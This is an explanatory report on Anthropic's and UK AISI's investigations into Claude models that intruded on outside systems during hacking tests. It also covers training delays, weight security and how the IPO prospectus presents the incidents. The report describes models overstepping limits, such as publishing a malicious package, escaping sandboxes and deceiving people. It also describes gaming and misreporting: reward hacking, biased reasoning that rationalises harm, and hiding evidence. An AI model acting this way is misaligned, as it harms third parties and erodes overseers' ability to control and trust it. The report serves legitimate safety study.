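By 31 August Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, which the September assessment calls biased reasoning and recklessness. A model shows biased reasoning when it reads evidence selectively, in ways that justify carrying on. It is reckless when it keeps pursuing a task even though doing so could cause harm.

Anthropic regards the intrusions as more serious cases of known problems. In an earlier business simulation, Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices after describing the practice as unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer's running programs to look for users' login details. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of anything this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had some signs of being real, others of being simulated, and no permitted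 solution.

The main change was in the kind of evidence. In July, Anthropic relied on the models' written reasoning, which can leave things out or serve as an excuse. The September assessment adds experiments that depend less on the model's own account.

Many of these use resampling. Researchers cut off a saved transcript at a chosen moment and let the model continue from there many times. A model's output varies between attempts, so the repeats show how likely each choice was. The researchers can also edit the transcript first, for example by adding a sign that a website is real. If the model then behaves differently, the edit is probably the reason. A Claude model makes up the response to each command, so no real system is at risk.

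A weakness of resampling is that the model continues from a history that may already contain harmful actions, which can make further ones more likely. Anthropic also relied on AI models to classify the outputs and couldn't check all of them by hand. It is more confident in comparisons between versions of an experiment than in any single percentage.

### How Mythos 5 handled the evidence

In the simplest experiment, Anthropic showed the output of each command from the Mythos 5 incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies rated 79% of the outputs as probably real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly called the evidence real only three times, about 1% of the time. It had treated 72% as part of a simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

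The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the fresh copies had to answer a direct question about each output, while the model in the run was working on something else and had not been asked. But that difference explains the 27% at most. When Mythos 5 did form a view during the run, it almost always concluded that the system was simulated, so it was misreading evidence that it could read correctly in isolation.

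Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. At about action 70, shortly after settling on the malicious package, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. The evidence had not weakened in that time, most of which the model had spent dealing with real email providers and phone-number services.

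Part of the fall may simply come from compaction, in which software replaces a transcript with a summary once it grows too long for the model to process. The model's admissions dropped to almost nothing after the first compaction and jumped back to about 40% after the second. If a summary records the simulation as a settled fact, the model has little reason to reconsider it.

Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read (27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise). When it admitted some risk, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it first put the chance that the target was real at 5%, but when asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure a lazy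 hedge and lowered it to 2% or less.

The strongest evidence against the July explanation comes from resampling. Just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to the package, the researchers added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details. The share of attempts in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of attempts, with or without the new evidence. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed everything was fake, making it doubt this should have made it attack less often.

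Mythos 5 did respond to blunter evidence. When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, it never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of attempts it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The model responded to the prospect of real harm only when the evidence left no doubt, which is a poor standard for anyone with access to other people's computers.

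The timing of a reminder also affected whether the model stopped. Anthropic inserted a message, written as if from a user, saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once 90% of the time when this message was the last thing it read. That fell to 55% when the model had taken one turn since the message, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

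Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. It found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. The effect is a problem for the rules Anthropic gave outside testers in August, which put the limits in the prompt. The prompt comes at the start of a run that may last for thousands of actions, and the model may have drifted far from it by the time the limits matter.

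Anthropic also used tools that describe Mythos 5's internal activity in words. The model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them the tools picked up an internal signal that it was real. The tools sometimes produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. It found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

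### The research model and Opus 4.7

The internal research model showed a milder form of the same bias. Fresh copies judged 66% of its evidence to be real, while the model itself had judged 31% of it to be real during its long debate about whether the internet was genuine. When Anthropic replayed the debate, the model wrongly concluded 75% of the time that the internet was simulated. But it was much more open about its bias than Mythos 5. When confronted with how it had treated the evidence, it admitted at least some bias in every answer.

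The research model also left real targets alone when it saw only unambiguous evidence that they were real, but it then always started looking for simulated ones to attack. A model that cannot end a task and keeps searching for a permissible target will eventually mistake someone's real machine for one.

Opus 4.7 instead accepted that the company was real and assumed it had permission. When asked what it was attacking, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had arranged to take part, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated company. Yet it questioned who owned the system, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of replays.

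Telling Opus 4.7 that access was forbidden changed its behavior far more than showing it evidence that the company was real. In the unedited transcript, the model went on to interact with the real company's system in about 69% of attempts, sometimes only to read public pages. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old only lowered the rate to about 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, and nearly all of those interactions were reading. A note from the operator forbidding access stopped the model completely. A clear statement of which systems were forbidden might therefore have prevented much of the harm in this incident, if the model still followed it after 1,800 actions.

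### How much the set-up explains

The false statement about internet access was in Anthropic's own prompt, so the company can't blame Irregular for the whole set-up. Anthropic then had to judge how well the models responded when they found out the statement was untrue. The real company's near-identical name made things worse for Opus 4.7.

Training may also have pushed the models towards assuming they were in a simulation. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic thinks its models may lean towards that assumption whenever they are unsure. In training, it is usually correct. A model that has encountered thousands of fake websites has some excuse for suspecting that another is fake, but acting aggressively because it believes it is in a simulation is harder to excuse.

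Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that AISI deliberately enabled internet access in the British case, so a mistaken connection can't explain what Mythos 5 did there. But the model again described the person it was deceiving as part of the test.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined that case for AISI. The researchers took the compaction summary Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but only when the researchers asked. When left to continue its task, it attacked in every sample,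 even with all 16 additions.

Adding a section that told Mythos 5 not to attack helped a great deal, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that this is a slightly unusual place for such an instruction, which would normally come in a prompt. The faulty prompt in some of AISI's original runs may also have contributed.

The reasons Mythos 5 gave are harder to blame on the set-up. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for AI coding tools, but a human programmer who uses such tools would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often models used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model tested. Every invalid argument they found favoured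 the conclusion that the maintainer was fake, whereas carelessness would presumably produce some mistakes in the other direction.

They suspect the bias comes from a drive to complete the assigned task, but say their evidence for this is indirect. Biased reasoning also makes misconduct harder to catch, because a monitor that reads a model's excuses may accept them.

A sealed test environment would have prevented the intrusions, a view Anthropic shares, and UK AISI insists that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. But sealing the environment would also have hidden the problem, and Mythos 5 might have earned a good score for its malicious package. Other organisations were harmed because the set-up was faulty, and the fault also caused much of Opus 4.7's confusion. It does not explain why Mythos 5 kept going at the same rate after writing that its target might be real.

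### Newer models in simulated exercises

Anthropic next asked whether Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came after Mythos 5, would have done the same. It first gave them the old transcripts up to the moments before the harmful actions and let each take one turn. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed itself to the package, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time when tested again, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. But in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back from attacking the neighbouring machines.

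A single turn in another model's transcript is a limited test, so Anthropic also built complete simulated exercises. In the main one, the model gets a hacking task on a realistic but fake internet, and the only solution lies outside the stated scope. An AI auditor simulates the environment and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something such as fake an identity, plant malicious code, deceive a person or break into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

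A second exercise gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. AISI separately ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through 100 simulated hacking scenarios and recorded how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. The table gives the results for the Claude models.

| Model | Severe harm in hacking exercise (Anthropic) | Attempted sandbox escape (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
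|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | not tested |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | not tested |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | not tested |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 0% |

Mythos 5 did worst in the hacking exercises, but the newer models' improvement is less clear than Anthropic's headline comparison suggests. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm about a third of the time, compared with about a fifth for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the older models behind two of the real intrusions. The gap is only about ten percentage points, and Anthropic warns against using the exercise to rank models closely. Still, it is odd to call the newer models' rate an improvement without mentioning that the older models' rate was lower. The trend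 is much better for sandbox escapes. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst there too, although its own figures show a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

The two laboratories' figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, about a third and about 1%, measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic counted any of several harmful acts, including a fake identity, while AISI counted only the last of five stages in an attack. The laboratories also used different scenarios.

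The best objection to both sets of exercises is that they were simulations. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after stating that the environment was fake. They were right, and nobody was hurt, so the rates could overstate what these models would do to real people.

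Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating such results as important evidence. Some models also write that they are in a simulation when they are working for real users, and Mythos 5 did so while attacking real people. A real target can therefore be harmed even when the model describes it as fake.

Models can also behave better because they recognise that someone is testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of AISI's scenarios. The newer Claude models, which are the ones that improved, raised it far more often, so AISI can't tell how much of the improvement is better conduct and how much is better detection of tests. The same doubt applies to Opus 5.5, the only model that never developed an attack in these scenarios.

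Some OpenAI models behaved the same way as Claude. GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of AISI's scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and GPT-5.5 in none. The GPT-6 Astra figure is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.5's result is only partly reassuring, because when it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. A more capable model with the same habits might have gone through with the attack.

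### Reward hacking and the missing root cause

Anthropic mainly suspects reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a program checks whether the model has succeeded. If that program is faulty and the model can pass by cheating, training makes cheating more likely next time. Anthropic suspects that a model trained this way learns not just individual tricks but a general tendency to get the result even when that means bypassing a limit.

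To test the idea, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real training environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The September assessment describes a test based on a simplified version of the attack that OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face. A Claude Opus 4.8 variant trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

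This is good evidence that heavy reward hacking can make a model dangerous. It is weaker evidence about what caused the intrusions, because Mythos 5, which published malware on PyPI, was among the eight models that never attacked the simulated Hugging Face.

The training records don't settle the question. Anthropic found mild biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, most often an argument that nobody would check whether the model had followed a rule. The rate did not rise during training, as it probably would have if training had rewarded such reasoning. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, which looked more like the PyPI incident, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that it was in a simulation. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card. These episodes were concentrated in tasks that required the model to operate a computer or website,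 some of which had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable.

Anthropic bears more responsibility for a decision it made about Mythos 5's training. It trained one version of the model with early forms of some impossible tasks, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and another version without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and there were weak signs that the tasks made models lazy. Anthropic released the version without the tasks and now calls removing them a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

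A later experiment supports this. The researchers took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained it on a wider set of such tasks. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The midway checkpoint averaged about 5.2 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, while the retrained version averaged 2.8. Models may therefore need specific practice in giving up, and Mythos 5 missed much of that practice.

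But these scores don't explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse than its predecessors. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 averaged about 4.5 to 4.7 on the same scale, so Mythos 5 was if anything slightly less biased. Yet it caused severe harm two to four times as often in the simulated hacking exercise. Either the scale doesn't measure what was wrong with Mythos 5, or something besides biased reasoning contributed to the harm. Anthropic says it has found no definitive root cause and does not fully understand why the problem was so severe in this model.

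### METR's investigation

AISI's study covers its own incident, so the analysis of the four intrusions in Irregular's exercises still comes from Anthropic, whose models carried them out. METR's investigation should provide an outside analysis. Under the agreement, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information. Järviniemi and colleagues write that AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate, independent review.

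METR is not known to have published any findings on the four intrusions by early December 2026. Its agreement with Anthropic covers an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. If that period began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, it ended in early November.

METR published two other assessments of Anthropic in the autumn, which are easy to confuse with this one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal risk report of August, and described the review as relatively lightweight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had much deeper access for that assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most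 informative.

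## What training was held back, and why?

Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that it had delayed the pre-training of a new frontier base model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft of the model weights. EconoTimes and Radar Digital both report this but paraphrase the passage, so Anthropic's exact wording is uncertain. Radar Digital adds that the company wanted to protect its intellectual property. Neither outlet gives a date or names the model, and Anthropic didn't say whether the delay had pushed back any launches.

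Five weeks after the filing, Amodei announced a delay that sounds much like the one in the prospectus. As far as is known, Anthropic has not said whether they are the same delay.

### The delay from November to January

Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. It had recently decided that training its next generation of models would require better security and alignment than it had at the time. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage.

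*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. He also said Anthropic would postpone the run again if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models) to safety work.

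This is plausibly the same delay that the prospectus describes. Both accounts describe a delay of more than a month to the pre-training of a new frontier model, with the security of the weights as a main purpose. Amodei's phrase "recently decided" is also consistent with a decision made before 26 October. If the two delays are the same, Anthropic had not yet lost any time when it filed, because the original start date was still at least a few days away.

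But the match isn't exact. The reports on the prospectus mention protection against theft but not alignment, and they describe the delay as having already happened. An earlier delay would also fit. In April, before the company submitted its first confidential draft on 1 June, some of Anthropic's researchers left pre-training for a time to work on security. However, Anthropic's August account of that spring doesn't mention a postponed pre-training run, so the November delay is more likely.

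The six-week delay applies to the training of a model that doesn't exist yet. Some coverage of the essay confused it with other decisions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model for six weeks. Johnson also quotes Amodei describing two holds on existing models. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers that block misuse weren't good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

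### Why the safeguards come before the training

A model can leak from the first day of training, because every checkpoint contains all its weights at that point. The earliest checkpoints are worth little because the model has barely learned anything. A checkpoint from late in pre-training contains most of what the finished base model will have learned, and a thief with enough computing power could complete the training privately.

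If a company started training with weaker protection and planned to improve it before the checkpoints became valuable, an intruder who got in early could stay hidden until then. Rebuilding the computing cluster's security in the middle of a run might also mean stopping the run. Theft of weights is irreversible, because the company can't make a stolen copy of a model stop working.

A stolen base model would be more dangerous in some ways than the Claude that customers use. Anthropic teaches a model to refuse harmful requests mostly after pre-training. Its classifiers are separate from the model's weights, so a thief wouldn't have to get past them either. In its proposals for US legislation, Anthropic (2026) counts unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

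Anthropic wrote in August that Mythos was capable enough to attract "well-resourced attackers", without saying who they might be. Foreign intelligence services are the obvious candidates, since they have the money and patience for a long operation and could use a model that is good at hacking. A competitor that stole Mythos would save the cost of training, and a criminal group could use the model or sell it. Insiders at Anthropic or at companies it works with are also a risk. In an online debate about Anthropic's older security rules, one critic imagined a senior executive at Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power, deciding to take a copy of Claude.

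RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Chinese developers may now have more reason to steal model weights because American companies have made distillation harder. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one, which requires access to the better model but not a copy of it. His suggestion is a guess, but the incentive he describes is real.

Anthropic says it now also has to guard against its own models breaking out of its systems, and against attackers using those models or others to break in. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, therefore covers weight security in its section on misaligned models, as one of the measures for blocking harmful actions.

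The company had begun a large security effort in early April. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems containing weights. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. A thief who reaches a frontier model's weights still has to get a very large file out, which is much harder when outgoing connections are blocked. Internal services now have to verify each other's identity before they communicate, so an intruder who takes over one can't simply request data from another. Anthropic also retired older infrastructure and extended its monitoring of individual machines. Neither EconoTimes nor Radar Digital says what else the company wanted in place before starting the run described in the prospectus.

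### What the Responsible Scaling Policy requires

Anthropic's earlier rules might have required such a delay. According to The Next Web, the central commitment of the 2023 policy was never to train a model without adequate safety measures. Anthropic restated the commitment in May 2025 for models capable of causing catastrophic harm. The policy required stronger protection for models that reached certain capability thresholds. One of the higher levels, the ASL-3 Security Standard, was meant to protect model weights from theft.

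Version 3.0 of the policy, dated 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause, according to the newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Anthropic replaced it with regular Risk Reports, outside review in some cases and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding. Some of the old safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic defines security in the roadmap as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. The security goal is a "major hardening" of internal systems against attempts to compromise the weights or the training. Anthropic aims to make "a strong majority" of the improvements on its list, so it could reach the goal with some of them undone. The August *Risk Report* lists five changes to the policy since the previous report, none of them to the security rules. The policy therefore doesn't appear to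 stop Anthropic from starting a training run before it meets its security goals. The higher standard that Amodei described in November seems to be voluntary.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the new version dropped the arrangements meant to keep Anthropic able to pause, and he worried that the company would no longer even consider pausing. That was too pessimistic, because Anthropic has since held back pre-training, releases and internal use, though no known rule required it to. He also complained that the policy required nothing before a release. That still matters, because if Anthropic sets the standard itself, it can also lower it when a competitor gets ahead.

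In October Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic wanted any slowdown to cover the whole industry and would not slow down alone. The November delay is a limited exception. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as still calling a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Ortutay reports that Amodei also wants to slow AI with a rule against training or releasing models above certain levels of capability unless their safeguards have improved to match. Anthropic removed a similar rule from its own policy in February, arguing mainly that it would be dangerous for one developer to pause to put safeguards in place while others carried on. A law would address that concern because it would bind Anthropic's competitors too.

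### The other pauses, freezes and rollbacks

Anthropic has interrupted its work for safety reasons many times in 2026, and most of these interruptions had nothing to do with theft.

| Date | What stopped | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | A reinforcement learning run for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic took back to an earlier checkpoint | Three days of training lost | Signs of reward hacking |
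| April 2026 | Changes to the RL environments in use | About a month | Faulty environments, and accidental training on the models' chain of thought |
| From early April 2026 | Most new product features, and the usual work of about 150 engineers and some researchers | Until each team met set criteria, in most cases by early summer | To strengthen security |
| From July 2026 | Hacking tests of unreleased models | Briefly for Anthropic's own tests; outside tests had resumed by 31 August | Intrusions into outside systems |
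| After the July disclosures | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still off on 31 August | To add monitoring and check the environments |
| Not stated (prospectus of 26 October) | Pre-training of a new frontier base model | More than a month | To protect the weights from theft |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks | To improve weight security and alignment |
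| Not stated (essay of 30 November) | General release of new frontier models | Not stated | Misuse classifiers below the required standard |
| Not stated (essay of 30 November) | Full internal use of a frontier model | Not stated | Further testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |

The February rollback is the only case in which Anthropic describes discarding completed training. Mythos Preview had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that didn't mention one. Some of its training environments did have a reviewer, and the model had apparently learned that addressing one increased its reward. It was also piling on disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared, changed the environments and resumed training.

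By spring the company was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. Automated tools flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide on each. Anthropic also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. Developers try to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and returned them to use only after repairing them. Anthropic doesn't say that its training runs also stopped that month. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the new checks as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

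The security effort, which ran at the same time, took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Some researchers moved from pre-training and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. This may have slowed the training of new models, but Anthropic doesn't say by how much.

The pauses after July were a response to the intrusions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused some work on its models over safety concerns. Before restarting its own hacking tests, Anthropic built a classifier that watches for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If it detects either, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

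The classifier needed changes before Anthropic could use it in reinforcement learning, where a model might learn to avoid detection rather than to stay inside. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a newer version of the classifier.

Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the two companies' training pauses as a direct result of "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies. The letter, which Amodei signed, asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary. It may have made the companies keener to publicise their pauses, but Anthropic had a more immediate reason to stop, because its test environments had just let models into other organisations' computers.

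### What a month's delay costs

The cost of a delay depends on how fast the company would otherwise have been moving. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. At that rate, a month without progress forgoes what used to take two months:

1 month × 2 = 2 months of progress at the earlier pace

The same calculation gives at least three months for the six-week delay Amodei announced. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a competitor, stopping completely for six weeks would halve its lead.

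These figures probably overstate the loss, because they assume that all progress stops. The delay covers pre-training and not the rest of Anthropic's research and development, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out. The company can use the computers for more reinforcement learning on existing models, for experiments or for serving customers. It was short of computing power as recently as the third quarter, so the machines are unlikely to stand idle. Suppose that half of the month's expected progress would have come from work that carries on regardless. The loss is then half as large:

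1 month × 2 × ½ = 1 month of progress at the earlier pace

Half is only an illustration, and nobody outside Anthropic knows the real share. Staff can also use the time to prepare a better training run, which would recover part of the loss later. But the more than 100 people who moved to safety work are not improving the models' capabilities. A new model can also speed up research on the next one, and a late start delays that speedup.

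Lotz reports that Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after finishing a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. If this wait applies to the delayed model, Anthropic will start using it for that research at least eight weeks later than originally planned.

The delay might also have set Anthropic back very little. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent these weeks on their later training anyway. In that case Amodei would be presenting a normal gap in the schedule as a sacrifice. Jacob Young replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR, what Johnson describes as "employee-like access" to its models. If that access extends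 to training plans, they could check whether a run had been due to start in November.

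## How does the prospectus present these events to investors?

Anthropic disclosed the intrusions and the training delay in the prospectus's risk factors, which list what might lower the value of its shares. It described both as events that had already happened. News reports of the passage on the intrusions include several reassuring findings from Anthropic's September assessment, but none of the reports includes the assessment's main finding, that the models had misbehaved.

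### A very long list of risks

The risk factors begin on page 26 of the prospectus. They fill 93 of its 335 pages, or about 28%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts them at 69,800 words, about four and a half times as many as in Meta's prospectus.

The length of the risk list is weak evidence of unusual danger. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The second-longest list in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that isn't known for posing a danger to humanity. CBS News also quotes an expert as saying of AI, "This is not an ordinary technology risk". That comment is about the content of the list, so it doesn't conflict with Ritter's point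 about the length.

Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills thought no company in modern history had gone to such extremes in an IPO filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, pointed out that the warnings were less surprising coming from Anthropic, because Amodei had already put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

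A prospectus has to describe risks by their effect on the business, and Anthropic's treats even human extinction this way. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic introduced its list of risks as scenarios that could harm its reputation, finances and results. It also warned that a catastrophe involving AI could cost more than the entire insurance industry could cover.

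### What had happened and what could happen

Risk factors tend to use the word "could", which can make it hard to tell events a company has already experienced from hypothetical ones. Anthropic's list contains many of both. The table separates them as far as press reports of the October version allow.

| Subject | What Anthropic reported as fact | What it said could follow | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
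| Security tests | Four models entered outside systems | AI systems could take harmful actions "at scale without human intervention" | Mills; ABC News |
| Training delay | Pre-training of a new base model began more than a month late | Slower progress than competitors, and delayed revenue | EconoTimes; Radar Digital |
| Safeguards | Some had already failed to stop misuse or misbehaviour | They could fail again | ABC News |
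| Weapons | Its most capable models had shown abilities that could help people make chemical or biological weapons | Future models would probably show them too | ABC News |
| Self-preservation | AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail | AI could try to manipulate people | Mills |
| Work inside Anthropic | Models wrote a large and growing share of its code | Misaligned models could damage its systems or the training of later models | Nolan |
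| Dispute with the Pentagon | The government designated it a supply-chain risk | Damage to its reputation, and delayed or lost sales | Nolan |

Of these events, the training delay has the clearest link to Anthropic's finances. EconoTimes reports a warning that safety measures may slow the improvement of Anthropic's models compared with its competitors' and affect its revenue growth. The delay was one such measure, but investors did not learn what it had cost.

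It is less clear what business harm Anthropic predicted from the intrusions. The obvious possibilities are lawsuits from the affected organisations, new regulation, and customers deciding Claude is too risky to let into their systems. The risk factors cover lawsuits and regulation in general, in passages that Mowshowitz, who went through the full text, headed "Someone Might Sue or Regulate Anthropic". No press report quotes a sentence connecting either to the four intrusions.

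The general warning about harmful actions is also milder than the facts. Anthropic wrote that AI systems "could" act harmfully without human intervention, but its own models had already broken into other organisations' computers during runs in which nobody replied to them for hours. Someone who read only this warning would think that nothing similar had happened yet. The warning does include the words "at scale", which imply something bigger than these intrusions, and Anthropic disclosed the intrusions in the same filing.

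### The intrusions compared with the September assessment

The prospectus kept the basic facts, including the configuration error, the notices to those affected, and the tests and training environments that Anthropic had suspended.

Radar Digital's summary is imprecise on two details. It gives 10 to 34 hours as the length of the unauthorised sessions, but those figures cover the models' whole runs, including time on legitimate targets. It also reports that the environment stayed online "despite instructions to block that access", but in its earlier accounts Anthropic said only that the prompts told the models there was no internet access. In both cases, the imprecision could come from the prospectus or from the summary.

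Both Mills and Radar Digital retell the January case, in which a model used a stored password to become an administrator. Neither mentions the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, or the real company whose users' data Opus 4.7 downloaded. That two journalists picked the same example on the same day suggests that Anthropic described it in more detail than the others. In September Anthropic was less concerned about this case than about the other three, so the emphasis makes more sense as a lawyer's choice than as a way to show how badly the models behaved. Stolen credentials, administrator access and personal data are standard elements of a data breach, which investors already understand.

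The prospectus differs most from Anthropic's September account in how it explains the incidents. In September Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and it treated both as alignment problems. According to Mills, Anthropic said in the prospectus that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic also found no evidence of coordination, according to Radar Digital.

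These statements agree with the September assessment, but they don't address what the assessment found wrong. The models caused harm by pursuing their assigned tasks too hard, so it is not very reassuring that they had no other goals. An investor who knew only the reported version of the passage would get roughly the explanation Anthropic gave in July, when it mainly blamed the test set-up.

The prospectus may still contain the September finding. Mowshowitz titled one section of his commentary "Claude Seems Pretty Misaligned to Anthropic", so he clearly found material on the subject in the text. But he also concluded that Anthropic mostly treated alignment problems as prosaic, which makes a prominent mention unlikely.

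Anthropic had taken the intrusions more seriously in its August risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models above "very low", citing the recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests. Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty. Investors would have found this useful alongside the "no evidence" statements. The reports on the prospectus also don't mention the British tests, which would have been useful to investors because Mythos 5 hid evidence of its actions during them.

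### Safety as a mission, a selling point and a liability

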